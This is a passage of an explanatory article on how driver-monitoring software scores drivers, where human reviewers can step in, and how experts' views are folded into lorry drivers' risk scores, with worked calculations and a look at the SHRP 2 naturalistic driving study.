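# Human judgement in the automatic assessment of drivers, when there is too much data to check by hand

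## Why driver data cannot all be checked by hand, and where a person can step in

Automated driver assessment uses software to turn driving records into a score, a label or an accusation, without a person deciding each case. Haulage firms, taxi platforms, insurers and road authorities use it because their vehicles and cameras record far more driving than their staff could look at. Human moderation means using human judgement to adjust or check these assessments, either case by case or through rules set beforehand. Having people check fewer cases raises throughput, the number of cases a system settles in a given time, but it also lets through some of the errors a person would have noticed. How much oversight is lost for each gain in throughput depends largely on which cases a person still sees.

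### What the records contain

Most of the data begins as telematics, meaning readings of position, speed, braking and engine use that a fitted box or the driver's phone sends from the vehicle. *Telematics in Insurance* (Qi, Woolway and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 recent studies of such data from an insurer's point of view. Two of its five authors work for Ticker, a telematics insurance firm. The review found that the commonly used variables were speed, acceleration, braking, cornering, time of day and distance.

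Video adds a view of the road ahead and, if a second lens points inwards, of the driver's face and hands. Motive, an American seller of fleet cameras, advertises a dash cam that combines video and audio with telematics, GPS and two motion sensors to detect a breaking window by its sound or a slight collision by its vibration. *Development of a unified Big Data fusion framework* (Alam, Al Haddad and colleagues, 2021) describes an EU project that planned to monitor 600 drivers of cars, buses, lorries and trains with a road-monitoring system, a phone app and a heart-rate sensor, to judge continuously whether each was driving within safe limits for the conditions.

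Roadside cameras photograph passing drivers and need no device in the vehicle. The offence has to be visible in a still image, and judging this can require fine distinctions. For example, a presentation by the Auburn University Transportation Research Institute on phone use at the wheel has separate categories for a phone in a pouch strapped to the arm, a phone strapped to the seat belt and a phone being passed to a passenger.

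Insurers use the data to set premiums and, as Qi and colleagues note, sometimes to cancel a policy or decline to renew it. Samsara, a large American fleet-monitoring company, reports in its *Form 10-K* (2026) that it has customers in construction, transport, utilities, government and food, with users in their operations, safety and compliance departments. It also sells software agents that carry out whole workflows, so the next user of a driver's score may be software rather than a person.

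### How a score is made

The simplest telematics score is a count of events divided by the distance driven. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a trial in Washington state in which teenage learners ran a monitoring app on their phones. The app used triggers, which are fixed rules for flagging moments in the data. It recorded a hard-braking event when the car slowed at about ⅓ g (about 7 mph every second) and a speeding event when the driver went 10 mph or more over the limit. The researchers divided each driver's events by the miles driven and multiplied by 100, so six hard stops in 400 miles would give a score of 1.5 per 100 miles.

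They then clustered the drivers by how often and for how long they braked, cornered or accelerated hard, sped, or handled the phone, and labelled the cluster with the highest averages "high risk". The label is relative, because some cluster will always have the highest averages, however careful the whole group may be.

Other scores differ mainly in how they are calculated. Some feedback schemes in Qi and colleagues' review marked speeding, braking and acceleration from 0 to 5 and averaged the marks. *Contextual Intelligent Decisions* (Mafeni Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues, 2022) used a risk score for lorry drivers from 0 to 100, which combines the number of harsh-braking and over-revving events with the seconds spent speeding or using excessive throttle.

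### Why the same hard stop can mean two things

Suppose one driver brakes at half a g because he was reading a message, and another does so because a child ran out between parked cars. The accelerometer records the same event, so each stop adds one to the count, even though the first is evidence of bad driving and the second may have saved a life. The child is a contextual factor, meaning a circumstance that affects driving and is usually missing from the score. Rain, traffic and a delivery deadline are others. Mafeni Mase and colleagues give the example of an earlier analysis that used telematics incidents to pick out Britain's best lorry drivers for an industry award. It took no account of weather or time pressure, so a driver with an easy round could outrank a better one with a hard round.

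The counts still have some value. Among the studies that Qi and colleagues reviewed, one found that harsh braking, night driving and large changes of speed were strong predictors of insurance claims. Another found that busier traffic and steeper roads made harsh events more likely, while phone use had only a minor influence. These findings can both be true, because a high count over thousands of miles reflects both the driver and the roads the employer sent the driver down, though a single event is much weaker evidence about either.

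Some events are recorded incorrectly. When GPS positions drift off the road, the software can match a vehicle to the wrong street, apply the wrong speed limit, and flag a driver who wasn't speeding. A phone lying on a seat can record ordinary vibration as a harsh event, and one loose in a cupholder can make a sharp corner look gentle.

The missing context can be added automatically, but this does not reliably improve the assessment. In one study of 12,145 drivers reviewed by Qi and colleagues, adding weather, land use and similar data improved the ability to distinguish drivers with accidents from those without by up to 8%, but another team's crash model performed worse with context than without it. Weather records may come from a slightly different place or hour than the driving. Some context data must also be bought, and the reviewers put the price of commercial traffic data for one study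 of 314 drivers at over £4,000.

### Is checking by hand really infeasible?

Mafeni Mase and colleagues argue that human moderation should be built into the software because people cannot feasibly regulate big data streams by hand. They give no figures for hours or staff, and support the claim by citing João Gama's 2010 textbook *Knowledge Discovery from Data Streams*. The book is about data mining, with applications that include GPS data and sensor networks, according to MOA's *Book “Knowledge Discovery from Data Streams” from João Gama*. IFCS 2022's *DataStreams PART II* (2022), a set of course slides that draws on Gama, defines a data stream as a continuous flow that arrives at high speed in a changing environment. According to the slides, a learning algorithm should take in new information as fast as it arrives and forget what is out of date.

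That requirement applies to algorithms and doesn't settle what people can do. Data that arrives too fast for anyone to read may still lead to few enough decisions that a person could read each one, so the claim needs to be checked with some arithmetic.

Take, purely as an illustration, a fleet of 1,000 lorries, each with one driver who drives 9 hours a day on 250 days a year. It produces 2.25 million hours of driving video a year from each camera angle. Let one full-time reviewer manage 1,500 hours of actual viewing in a year. The staff that the fleet needs then depends on what it asks them to do:

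| Task for the reviewers | Hours a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Watch all the video at normal speed | 2,250,000 | 1,500 |
| Watch all of it at eight times normal speed | 281,250 | 188 |
| Watch a random 1% at normal speed | 22,500 | 15 |
| Spend 5 minutes on each of five alerts per lorry per day | 104,167 | 69 |
| Spend 30 seconds on each of the same alerts | 10,417 | 7 |
| Spend 10 minutes on each driver's weekly score | 8,333 | 6 |

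Mafeni Mase and colleagues are right that the data cannot all be checked by hand if a person has to watch everything, since the fleet would need three reviewers for every two lorries. For the alerts, the claim is wrong or at least needs qualifying, because seven people can look at all 1.25 million if half a minute is enough for each. The weekly scores, which are close to what the researchers wanted to moderate, need only six people at ten minutes per driver. But a reviewer who must find out about the rain, the queue and the deadline behind each of a week's 25 alerts will need about two hours per driver, which raises the number of reviewers to about 69.

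Whether people can check the data by hand therefore depends on the question and on how long each case takes. In the version that takes less work, seven reviewers see under half of one per cent of the footage. The rest are cleared cases, which are records that the software has passed as harmless and that normally no person sees.

One research team checked by eye whether software had matched the GPS tracks of 8,756 trips to the right roads. Qi and colleagues call that approach "impractical" for the millions of trips in an insurer's files. At an assumed minute per trip, the team's check would take about 146 hours, and checking a million trips would take eleven full-time reviewers about a year. An insurer could pay eleven people, but probably would not do so just to confirm which roads cars were on.

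The large suppliers collect far more data than a fleet of 1,000 would produce. In Samsara's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives cited dash-cam imagery from hundreds of millions of miles of road every day and more than 25 trillion data points a year, a total repeated in the company's results release. Both figures are Samsara's own, and the second is hard to use because a data point can be as small as one speed reading. The mileage is more useful, since at an average of 50 mph every hundred million miles means two million hours of driving. Samsara's customers therefore record at least about as much in a day as the illustrative fleet does in a year. Renaissance Capital's *Fleet management software provider Motive Technologies files for a $100 million IPO* (2025) reports, from a company filing, that Motive draws data from more than a million vehicles and other assets for nearly 100,000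 customers.

### Why most alerts can be false when the software is good

Filtering by software makes the workload manageable, but many of the cases it flags may not be real. A flagged case is a record that the software has marked as a possible event or offence, usually because its score is above a set threshold. Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. A system can have high recall and low precision, and it usually does when the behaviour is rare.

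Suppose that drivers hold a phone in 1 of every 1,000 clips. The software flags 95% of the clips with a phone and, by mistake, 1% of the clips without one. Out of 100,000 clips, 100 show a phone and the software flags 95 of these. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. The reviewers receive 1,094 clips, of which 95 are real, so the precision is 95/1,094, or about 9%. In general, with a base rate *b* (how common the behaviour is), recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

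precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Harmless clips outnumber the others so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If the behaviour appeared in 1 clip in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same software would reach a precision of 49%. Crashes, which American researchers have looked for in 5.5 million recorded trips, are far rarer than 1 in 1,000.

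A detection rate on its own is little help in predicting how many accusations will be false. The chief executive of Motive told the trade magazine Work Truck that its camera had detected almost 90% of unsafe behaviour in the cab during track tests. That figure is the camera's recall in staged driving. The number of drivers it would wrongly accuse on an ordinary day depends instead on its false-alarm rate and on how often drivers misbehave.

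A precision of 9% may be tolerable or disastrous, depending on what happens after a clip is flagged. If a person looks at each flagged clip for 30 seconds, the 1,094 clips take about nine hours, against 833 hours for all 100,000. This cuts the human work by a factor of 91 and misses 5 of 100 real cases, which most employers would consider a good trade. If flags go straight onto drivers' records, the fleet saves those nine hours but records 999 false offences alongside 95 true ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but also lower recall, and the additional missed cases would be among the cleared clips, which nobody checks.

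### Where a person can step in

People can enter an automated assessment before it runs, while it runs or after it has finished.

A person can step in earliest when the rules are set. Motive's chief executive told Work Truck that fleets can choose which events set off an alert and at what threshold, and can have the camera upload video only if the driver persists after a warning. Mafeni Mase and colleagues' proposal also puts human judgement into the rules, by recording experts' views of contextual factors once and applying them to every lorry driver's score. Rules can cover every driver at once with almost no work per case, but only for circumstances that their author foresaw and the sensors can measure. The system has no data on the child between the parked cars, for example, so no rule could take the child into account.

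People also step in when they label the examples from which a model learns what a phone or a yawn looks like. This takes a lot of work. TechRepublic's *Alphabet-backed Motive Gears Up for IPO Amid AI Expansion and Legal Battles* reports that about 400 of Motive's 4,508 employees, or roughly one in eleven, were full-time data annotators in September 2025. Annotators can correct a kind of mistake that the model makes repeatedly, but they cannot step in when it later misjudges a particular driver. If they label examples wrongly, the model will learn their errors.

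A person can review the cases that the software flags. This can catch false alarms, including all 999 in the phone example if the reviewers are attentive and the clips show enough, but it cannot find anything that the software missed. The Auburn University Transportation Research Institute acknowledges this limitation in its results, whose offence rates count only images that the AI model captured and human reviewers then confirmed. If the reviewers confirmed correctly, the true rate is at least as high as the reported one, but how much higher is unknown.

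With deferral, the software decides the clear cases, whether for or against the driver, and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. This saves more time than reviewing every flag. The reviewer can catch errors near the threshold, but never sees cases that the software gets wrong with high confidence.

Checking samples is the only routine way to learn about the cleared cases. A random sample can show how often a system makes mistakes, but it does not help drivers outside the sample, and it must be very large to measure rare behaviour. In the phone example, 5 missed clips are among the 98,906 cleared ones, so a reviewer who spent a full working day checking 1,000 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding any. In a spot check, by contrast, a second person reviews some or all of the finished human decisions. This can expose a careless or overly strict reviewer, but it cannot recover a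 clip that no reviewer received.

A person can step in for the last time at the appeal, when the driver can supply information that the sensors lacked. An appeal can bring to light a wrongly recorded speed limit or a child in the road, but only if the driver learns of the accusation, remembers the moment and thinks an appeal is worth the trouble. Appeals will rarely reveal offences that the software missed, because the driver has no reason to report them. In the trial that the National Academies describe, learners could make a very light form of appeal by relabelling a trip as one they had taken as a passenger. The researchers then dropped the trip, even if the algorithm had identified the learner as the driver. Taking the learner's word was reasonable in a study where the app gave no feedback on trips. An employer or a court with a penalty at stake would want someone to look into the claim,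 and that person can help only if they have the authority, competence and information to change the result. Lawyers call a review that meets those conditions meaningful human intervention.

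## Recording experts' judgement once and applying it to every lorry driver's score

Mafeni Mase and colleagues developed their proposal, Expert-centered Driver Assessment, at the University of Nottingham. Microlise, a British telematics firm, helped pay for the work and employs one of the paper's seven authors. The researchers asked people in the haulage industry how much rain, deadlines, moods and cameras affect driving. They reduced the answers to one number for each circumstance, then used those numbers to raise or lower a driver's risk score without anyone reviewing the individual case.

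Recording experts' judgement once takes far less time than reviewing every driver by hand. In *A data analysis framework to rank HGV drivers*, the award analysis that the researchers criticise for ignoring context, Figueredo, Quinlan and colleagues started with over 90,000 drivers of heavy goods vehicles and shortlisted 46. Checking the weather and deadlines each driver faced, at ten minutes a driver, would have taken 15,000 hours, or a year's work for ten full-time reviewers. If each of the nine people in the Nottingham workshops gave ten hours and each of the 93 survey respondents gave half an hour (both figures are guesses), they spent about 137 hours in total. A fleet of 1,000 lorries produces 50,000 weekly scores in a year, so that is about ten seconds a score, and less for every further year that the firm reuses the answers. The drawback is that no person sees any of those scores before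 they take effect.

### Who supplied the judgement

The researchers began with a list of contextual factors from earlier studies. Between September and November 2020 they revised it in five online workshops with a professor of psychology, three fleet managers and five researchers who worked on driver assessment. The group removed the vehicle's weight and age as irrelevant and rest breaks as outdated under newer British rules. It replaced the time of day with the start, middle and end of the shift, because lorry drivers start work at all hours. It also added moods and kinds of weather. Of the 31 factors on the final list, 17 were new. Eleven describe the driver's state, such as tired or calm. Six concern shifts, traffic and deadlines, six concern cameras and telematics, and eight concern weather and light.

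No lorry driver attended the workshops. To make up for this, the researchers interviewed the first six people who completed the questionnaire, two of them drivers, and asked whether anything was missing. They defended the small group by saying that more people would have brought too many opinions and too much noise. This reasoning is odd because the study was designed to capture differences of opinion.

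The questionnaire was shared through LinkedIn, the university and a transport research group. Ninety-three people completed it without pay: 20 lorry drivers, 23 researchers, 24 fleet managers and 26 road safety professionals. The drivers had 23 years of experience on average, but those who respond to a questionnaire shared this way may not be typical of the trade. The researchers who ran the survey warn against drawing statistical conclusions from samples of this size.

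Each question asked how a factor affects a lorry driver's performance, on a scale from 1 (strong negative impact) through 5 (no impact) to 9 (strong positive impact). Respondents could mark a range instead of a single point. Someone sure that happiness greatly improves driving would mark 9, while someone who thought its effect could be anything from none to strongly positive would mark 5 to 9. The width of the range shows how unsure the person was, which an ordinary questionnaire would not record.

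### How the ranges become one number

The researchers combined the ranges using fuzzy sets. An ordinary set either contains a value or doesn't. A fuzzy set contains it to some degree between 0 and 1, called its membership. Under the Interval Agreement Approach, which Christian Wagner and colleagues published in 2015, the membership of a point on the scale is the share of experts whose range covers it:

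membership of *x* = (number of ranges that contain *x*) / (number of experts)

In the paper's example, three experts from one profession answer with the ranges [1,2], [1,3] and [2,4]. All three ranges contain the point 2, so its membership is 1. Two of them, [1,3] and [2,4], contain 2.5, so its membership is 2/3. Only [2,4] contains 3.5, so its membership is 1/3. Plotted along the scale, these values form a stepped curve that is highest where the experts agree most. The method does not require opinions to follow a bell curve, and it keeps eccentric answers instead of deleting them as outliers.

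Each profession gets its own curve for each factor. In the example, three experts from a second profession answer [1,5], [1.5,4] and [1,6], which gives a wider and vaguer curve. The researchers then overlay the professions' curves, counting each profession equally, in a general type-2 fuzzy set. This adds a second layer of weights to show how many professions agree. At 2.5, the first profession's curve reaches 2/3 and the second's reaches 1. The part below 2/3 lies under both curves and gets a high weight, while the part between 2/3 and 1 lies under only the second and gets a lower weight.

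The software needs a single number to adjust a score, so the last step is to calculate the centroid, the point where the shape would balance if cut out of card. The centroid of the first profession's curve alone is 2.3, which is also the average of the midpoints of the three ranges (1.5, 2 and 3), weighted by their widths (1, 2 and 2).

This weighting gives the most influence to the experts with the most doubt, although the researchers intended everyone to have equal weight. An expert who marks a range of 1 to 5 counts for four times as much as one who marks 2 to 3, and an expert who is certain enough to mark a single point hardly counts at all, because that range has zero width. How finely the software samples the scale changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

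### Where the experts disagreed

The researchers measured agreement between professions with Jaccard similarity, which divides the area two curves share by the total area they cover. Scores range from 0 for curves that never overlap to 1 for identical curves. In the example, the two professions' curves share an area of 1.67 out of 3.83, which gives a score of 0.43.

Fleet managers differed most from the other groups. Their similarity was below 0.5 on 27 of the 31 factors with drivers, on 27 with road safety professionals and on 30 with researchers. The other three groups were more similar to one another, but each pair still fell below 0.5 on 17 or 18 factors. Mafeni Mase and colleagues take these figures as proof that a survey has to include several professions.

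Two groups can have a low similarity score without holding opposite views. In the example, the two professions' ranges centre on similar values, and the score is below 0.5 largely because the second group is less sure. Two groups that answered exactly 2 and exactly 3 would score 0, although both think the factor is harmful. Managers and drivers scored only 0.18 on time pressure. However, the managers' most common answer was 1, the strongest harm on the scale, and the combined figure for all four professions was 2.45, so it is unlikely that any of the groups thought deadlines were harmless. Most of the disagreement must have been about how much harm deadlines do.

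Drivers and road safety professionals had a much higher similarity score, 0.47, but they disagreed about driver-facing cameras. Most drivers said that these cameras make driving worse, while the professionals said that they make it better. Mafeni Mase and colleagues suggest that drivers may dislike the use of the footage for punishment, or the loss of privacy, since the same drivers rated road-facing cameras favourably. They add that relying on drivers alone could give a wrong answer, because an earlier study by members of the team had found fewer incidents when lorries carried both kinds of camera. That study looked at coaching as well as monitoring, so the cameras may not account for the whole reduction. Mafeni Mase had already argued publicly, in Horizon CDT's *Camera monitoring significantly improves safety of HGV driving* (2020), a news item from his doctoral training centre, that the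 government could require cameras in every haulage company's lorries, though he acknowledged the privacy concerns.

Drivers also most often answered that rain has no impact, while the other three groups thought it harmful. An adjustment based on drivers' opinions alone would therefore have given them little or no allowance for wet roads.

The type-2 fuzzy set records these disagreements, but reducing it to its centroid removes them. If half the experts rate a camera at 3 and half at 7, the centroid is 5, or "no impact", which none of them believes. Averaging is one defensible way to settle a disagreement, but the driver's score, given to two decimal places, doesn't show that the experts were split.

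### How the adjustment changes a driver's score

The researchers demonstrated the method on four invented drivers. The drivers' risk scores come from an earlier system, also built with fuzzy sets, that Mafeni Mase, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) presented in *Capturing uncertainty in heavy goods vehicles driving behaviour*. The system can treat a driver's braking as partly moderate and partly high, instead of calling it "high" as soon as it passes a fixed limit. Driver A's harsh braking, for instance, is moderate to degree 0.2 and high to degree 0.8. Drivers A and B both brake harshly and speed a great deal, and each scores 83.09 out of 100. Drivers C and D speed and over-use the throttle, and each scores 75.24.

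For the adjustment, the researchers average the impact numbers of the circumstances that applied to a driver. They then rescale the average so that 1 on the survey scale becomes a multiplier of 0.5, 5 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 1.5:

multiplier = 0.5 + (average impact − 1) / 8

Driver A drove in the rain (3.78) under high time pressure (2.45). These values average about 3.11, which gives a multiplier of 0.764 and lowers the score from 83.09 to 63.48. Driver B drove in the same rain under low time pressure (7.55), which gives a multiplier of 1.084 and raises the score from 83.09 to 90.06.

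| Driver | Score before | Circumstances and their impact | Multiplier | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.09 | High time pressure 2.45, rain 3.78 | 0.764 | 63.48 |
| B | 83.09 | Low time pressure 7.55, rain 3.78 | 1.084 | 90.06 |
| C | 75.24 | No cameras 4.36, energetic 6.02 | 1.023 | 76.97 |
| D | 75.24 | Cameras 5.76, energetic 6.02 | 1.111 | 83.59 |

Anyone can follow these steps, which is an advantage over a model that produces a score without visible reasons. A manager could tell driver A that the deadline and the rain took about 20 points off, and a driver who wanted to contest a score would know which facts to dispute.

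Driver B's increase has less support. The questionnaire asked about time pressure but had no item for low time pressure, so no respondent supplied the 7.55. It equals 10 − 2.45, the mirror image of the figure for high pressure on a scale centred on 5. This assumes that a reasonable deadline helps a driver exactly as much as a tight one hurts. A similar assumption may be roughly true for cameras, where respondents rated both presence (5.76) and absence (4.36) and the two ratings nearly mirror each other. For deadlines it is a guess, and it leaves driver B seven points worse off.

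### Small changes to the formula, large changes to the score

The researchers describe their example as a simple illustration and mention other ways to combine the factors, such as taking the lowest impact, weighting the factors or asking experts for explicit rules. They chose the range of 0.5 to 1.5 after trying several, because it seemed the most appropriate, and leave it to whoever runs the system to pick another. Recalculating the scores of drivers A and B shows how much depends on these choices:

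| Calculation | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 63.5 | 90.1 |
| One factor with no impact (5) added | 70.0 | 87.7 |
| Ten factors with no impact added | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| Rain left out | 56.6 | 109.6 |
| Lowest impact used instead of the average | 56.6 | 70.4 |
| Multipliers from 0.8 to 1.2 instead of 0.5 to 1.5 | 75.3 | 85.9 |

A factor that the experts consider irrelevant should not change the score. Under averaging, adding one such factor raises driver A's score by more than six points because it dilutes the effect of the deadline and the rain, and adding ten removes most of the allowance for them. A firm could therefore add harmless-looking items to its list so that its drivers' excuses barely affected their scores.

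Driver A scores 56.6 when the deadline is the only circumstance on record. Adding rain, which the experts think makes driving harder, raises the score to 63.5, because rain is rated less harmful than the deadline and pulls the average towards neutral. Driver A therefore gets a smaller allowance for two difficulties than for one. The firm could reduce the problem by using the same categories for everyone, so that each driver always has one entry for weather and one for deadlines. The published example instead adjusts A and B for deadlines and weather but C and D for cameras and mood.

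Leaving rain out also gives driver B a score of 109.6, above the scale's maximum of 100. Any driver with a score above about 67 can exceed 100 if conditions are favourable enough. A cap would prevent this, but the scores would no longer distinguish between drivers who reached it. If the software used the lowest impact instead of the average, driver B's score would drop to 70.4, well below the unadjusted 83.09. The choice between the average and the lowest impact therefore determines whether driver B's circumstances raise or lower the score, and none of the 93 respondents was asked about it.

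The adjusted score also depends on whose opinions are used. Using the managers' most common answer for time pressure instead of the combined figure would put driver A at 56, and using the drivers' most common answer for rain would put A at 70. Reporting the adjusted score as a range of that width would probably be more honest.

All of this depends on the software having data on the circumstances. Mafeni Mase and colleagues propose to take shift times from dispatch systems, traffic from road cameras or online maps, and weather from images or weather services. They would detect some moods from driver-facing video, but most of the surveyed drivers said that such cameras make them drive worse. They offer no way to detect time pressure, the factor that separates A from B. The obvious source is the employer's schedule, but the employer may not regard it as tight.

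The example gives one weather label to a driver's whole record, as if it had rained throughout. In a real week, a hard stop on a dry Tuesday shouldn't be judged more leniently because it rained on Thursday. The firm would have to adjust each event or trip separately and then add up the results, which requires much more precise data on the circumstances than a weekly label.

### Excusing the driver or estimating the danger

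In Mafeni Mase and colleagues' own calculations, driver D scores 83.59 with the cameras. Changing D's entry from "presence" to "absence" makes D identical to driver C, who scores 76.97, so removing the cameras lowers D's score by more than six points. Mafeni Mase and colleagues mistakenly treat 83.59 as the score without the cameras and conclude that D would have been riskier without them.

The researchers' sentence makes more sense if the adjusted score estimates how the driver would have behaved in neutral conditions. Cameras and an energetic mood helped driver D, who would presumably have had more incidents without them, so the formula raises D's score. By the same logic, 63.48 is a guess at how driver A would drive with an ordinary deadline in ordinary weather. It is sensible for an employer to want to know this, but it doesn't measure how dangerous driver A's lorry is today.

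Drivers A and B braked harshly and sped to the same degree, but the adjustment moves A from "very high" risk to "moderate" and leaves B at "very high". A manager's deadline does not make A's speeding any safer for a cyclist beside the lorry, and rain makes speeding more dangerous. A safety manager with time to talk to only one driver would choose B, although A may be more likely to hit someone that afternoon.

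Whether to adjust the score therefore depends on its use. The researchers have a strong argument for adjusting it when deciding on an award, a bonus or a dismissal. Drivers who ignore a deadline put their jobs at risk, so it is unfair to judge them as if they had chosen the pressure. The unadjusted score is closer to what matters when deciding which lorry to stop tonight. For insurance, the choice depends on the driver's future work. If driver A will have the same round next year, the premium should reflect the dangers of that round. If A is about to move to an easier one, the adjusted score might predict A's claims better, provided that the experts have judged the size of each effect correctly.

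A single adjusted score could also reward an employer for making matters worse. If a firm tightened every deadline and its drivers drove as before, the score of a driver like B in the rain would fall from 90 to 63, and the fleet would look safer only because its deadlines were tighter. Keeping the unadjusted score as well would avoid this. The gap between the two would show how much of the recorded risk the firm attributes to its own schedules, and a firm that saw a gap of 20 points might do better to relax the deadline than to adjust the score.

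The questionnaire covered what affects driving but not who is responsible, so its results cannot show which factors should excuse a driver. Its factors include "distracted" and "aggressive". Any factor that harms driving lowers the multiplier, so if aggression had an impact of 2 (an illustrative figure), being aggressive would reduce a driver's score from 83.09 to 51.93. The researchers note that software can recognise aggressive driving from telematics incidents, so the same hard stops could raise a driver's score and then be used to reduce it.

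They did not apply the formula to these factors, and Mafeni Mase's wider project classifies factors more sensibly. In *Expert Moderation of HGV Driving Data*, Mafeni Mase groups distraction and mood with the driver's risky behaviour and treats weather, road shape and delivery pressure as external. Tiredness fits neither group neatly, because a driver may be tired from staying up late or from the employer's rota, and detecting a yawn on camera does not show which was the cause.

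### Whether the adjusted scores are any better

Mafeni Mase and colleagues showed that experts' opinions can be collected and inserted into a score, but they had no real drivers to test the result on and did not compare any adjusted score with crashes, insurance claims or later incidents. A fair test would follow drivers who change rounds and see whether their adjusted scores from the old round predict incidents on the new one better than their unadjusted scores do.

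The doctoral thesis that followed, *Context-aware intelligent decisions* (Mafeni Mase, 2023), replaces the single multiplier with fuzzy expert systems, which combine detected behaviour and external factors through rules based on experts' knowledge. Arranging the rules in a hierarchy made the reasoning simpler than putting every factor into one large set. Mafeni Mase concludes that the assessments are "realistic, reliable and fair", and explains that the project turned to experts because comprehensive data on driving risk were lacking. That is a good reason to ask experts, but the lack of data also makes it hard to check whether they are right.

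In *Assessing Human Drivers*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, Driessen (2025) analysed two years of data from 180 lorry drivers. In the unadjusted counts, drivers who braked harshly more often per hour also tended to have more traffic fines and more damage incidents. The rank correlations were 0.32 and 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the drivers rank in the same order on both measures. Harsh braking was less common among drivers with higher average speeds (−0.37) and larger engines (−0.29), probably because long motorway runs in big lorries need less braking than city deliveries. A correlation of 0.22 with damage is a poor basis for disciplining any one driver, and Driessen concludes that simple telematics measures need context before anyone applies them to an individual.

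The thesis also reports that the 37 driving examiners whom Driessen and his co-workers interviewed liked the idea of using graphs of speed and braking to explain a failed test, but wanted the verdict left to a person who had seen the whole drive. In a survey of 3,708 Dutch lorry drivers, some said that real-time tracking through the on-board computer made them feel watched and added to the pressure of work. If it does, a fair score based on a driver's hard stops would have to allow for the effect of the equipment that records them.

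### Taking the context from the video instead

Driessen tried to obtain context from each moment of driving, without a survey of what usually matters. *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment* (Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues, 2024) compares human driving with Openpilot, open-source software that can steer, accelerate and brake a car under a driver's supervision. The researchers modified Openpilot to replay a recorded drive. From the forward video and the vehicle's speed, the software calculates how fast it would drive at each instant, and the researchers compare this with what the human did.

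Driessen drove three short scenarios in a simulator, aiming for 50 km/h. In the first, he braked gently for two stationary buses. In the second, he braked hard for the same buses at the last moment. In the third, a bus came out from behind a wall and forced him to brake hard. An ordinary trigger would probably flag both hard stops, but openpilot's preferred speed distinguished them. With the stationary buses, it fell well before Driessen braked, so his late reaction to a visible obstacle produced a large disagreement. With the hidden bus, it fell only when he was already slowing down, so the disagreement was small for this justified emergency stop.

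This could deal with the child who runs out between parked cars. It would also fit easily into an existing system, since a fleet could replay only the hard stops its triggers had already picked out, with no person involved. But the evidence consists of three simulated drives by one of the researchers, who knew what each was meant to show, and Driessen and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They have not yet established how much disagreement should count against a driver. They also expect the software to make mistakes, so they would look for drivers who consistently differ from it over a long period instead of judging single events. That would help with a driver's yearly score but not with a disciplinary case over one stop. On empty stretches of road, Openpilot's target speed was higher than Driessen's own speed, which suggests that it may be too lenient on speeding. It also has no information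 about deadlines, so it would treat driver A and driver B alike.

Another chapter of the thesis uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model released by OpenAI in 2023 that can answer questions about pictures. The researchers showed it 210 still images from a car driving on German roads and used 24 prompts to ask about risk, stress, difficulty and similar qualities. They combined the answers into one score per image, which had a correlation of 0.78 with the average rating people had given the same image. The correlation rose to 0.83 when they added the car's speed, the number of people in view and the size of the objects that another program had detected. Those three measures alone had reached 0.75, so GPT-4V added a useful but modest improvement.

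It also depended on rating each image many times. When the researchers showed GPT-4V one image at a time, it gave a score of 20 out of 100 in 74% of cases, and the correlation was only 0.38. Results improved when it rated images in groups of four, with each image appearing many times in different groups. One such experiment ran 11,471 prompts in 1.8 hours and cost $287, or about $1.37 per image, with each image rated more than 200 times. At that price, assessing one image from each of the 1.25 million yearly alerts in the illustrative fleet would cost about $1.7 million, far more than the wages of the seven people who could spend half a minute on each alert. These prices are for a model from 2023, and newer models may well change the comparison.

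This method also uses human opinion as the standard that the software has to match. 1,378 online workers each rated 100 of the images by how risky they looked to a driver. GPT-4V's agreement with them shows that it can imitate an average person's impression of a street. The images had no crash records, so the experiment could not test whether the streets that looked risky were the ones where people got hurt.

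## Finding crashes in 5.5 million recorded trips

The recordings of the SHRP 2 naturalistic driving study include real crashes, unlike the images that online workers rated for risk. SHRP 2 was the second US Strategic Highway Research Program, and a naturalistic study records people driving their own cars in daily life. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers fitted more than 3,300 cars in six parts of the country with four cameras each, plus radar and motion sensors. About 3,400 drivers produced two petabytes of data. *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than a million hours of driving. Watching it all once would take about 670 people a year, at 1,500 hours each.

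The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which prepared the data, had its reviewers confirm who was driving on each trip and find and describe the crashes. They looked at nearly every trip to confirm the driver, but at parts of only 6.7% of the trips to find and describe crashes.

### Confirming who was driving

The cameras ran whenever anyone drove the car, including friends and relatives who had never agreed to take part. According to the National Academies, ethics boards allowed this on condition that the researchers deleted the trips of drivers who had not consented. Someone therefore had to identify the driver of every trip before anyone could use the data.

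The institute first planned to have face-recognition software identify consented drivers' trips and people verify a sample, according to *Identification of Consented Driver Trips in the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (McClafferty, Perez and Hankey, 2015). The study needed identifications that were 99% reliable. The software did not come close in tests, partly because of poor lighting and low image resolution, so people did the matching.

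Reviewers identified drivers by looking at very little of each trip. For each car, they first watched face video from 20 to 30 random trips to find reference pictures of every driver who had consented. Software then divided each trip into three parts and took 3 to 20 snapshots of the driver's face from each part. A reviewer compared the snapshots with the reference pictures and chose a name code from a list. An experienced reviewer could process 400 to 800 trips an hour. The average, including quality control, was 240 an hour, or 15 seconds a trip.

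The job still took about 35,000 reviewer hours over three years. Staff checked 6,483,997 trip files, nearly 99% of those collected, and removed about 971,000, mostly because they could not match the driver to anyone who had consented. All but nine of the 3,358 vehicles had at least one of these unmatched drivers, so assuming that the owner was always at the wheel would have been a serious mistake. Reviewers looked at a few dozen pictures of a driver's face, which showed almost nothing about how that person drove.

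### Rules for picking out the moments

To find crashes in the remaining 5,512,900 trips, the institute ran a dozen triggers over the sensor data and had people check the flagged moments on video. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) sets out the rules. The hard-braking trigger flagged any moment when a car slowed at 0.65 g or more, about 14 mph every second. Another trigger flagged a sideways force of at least 0.75 g that lasted 0.2 seconds.

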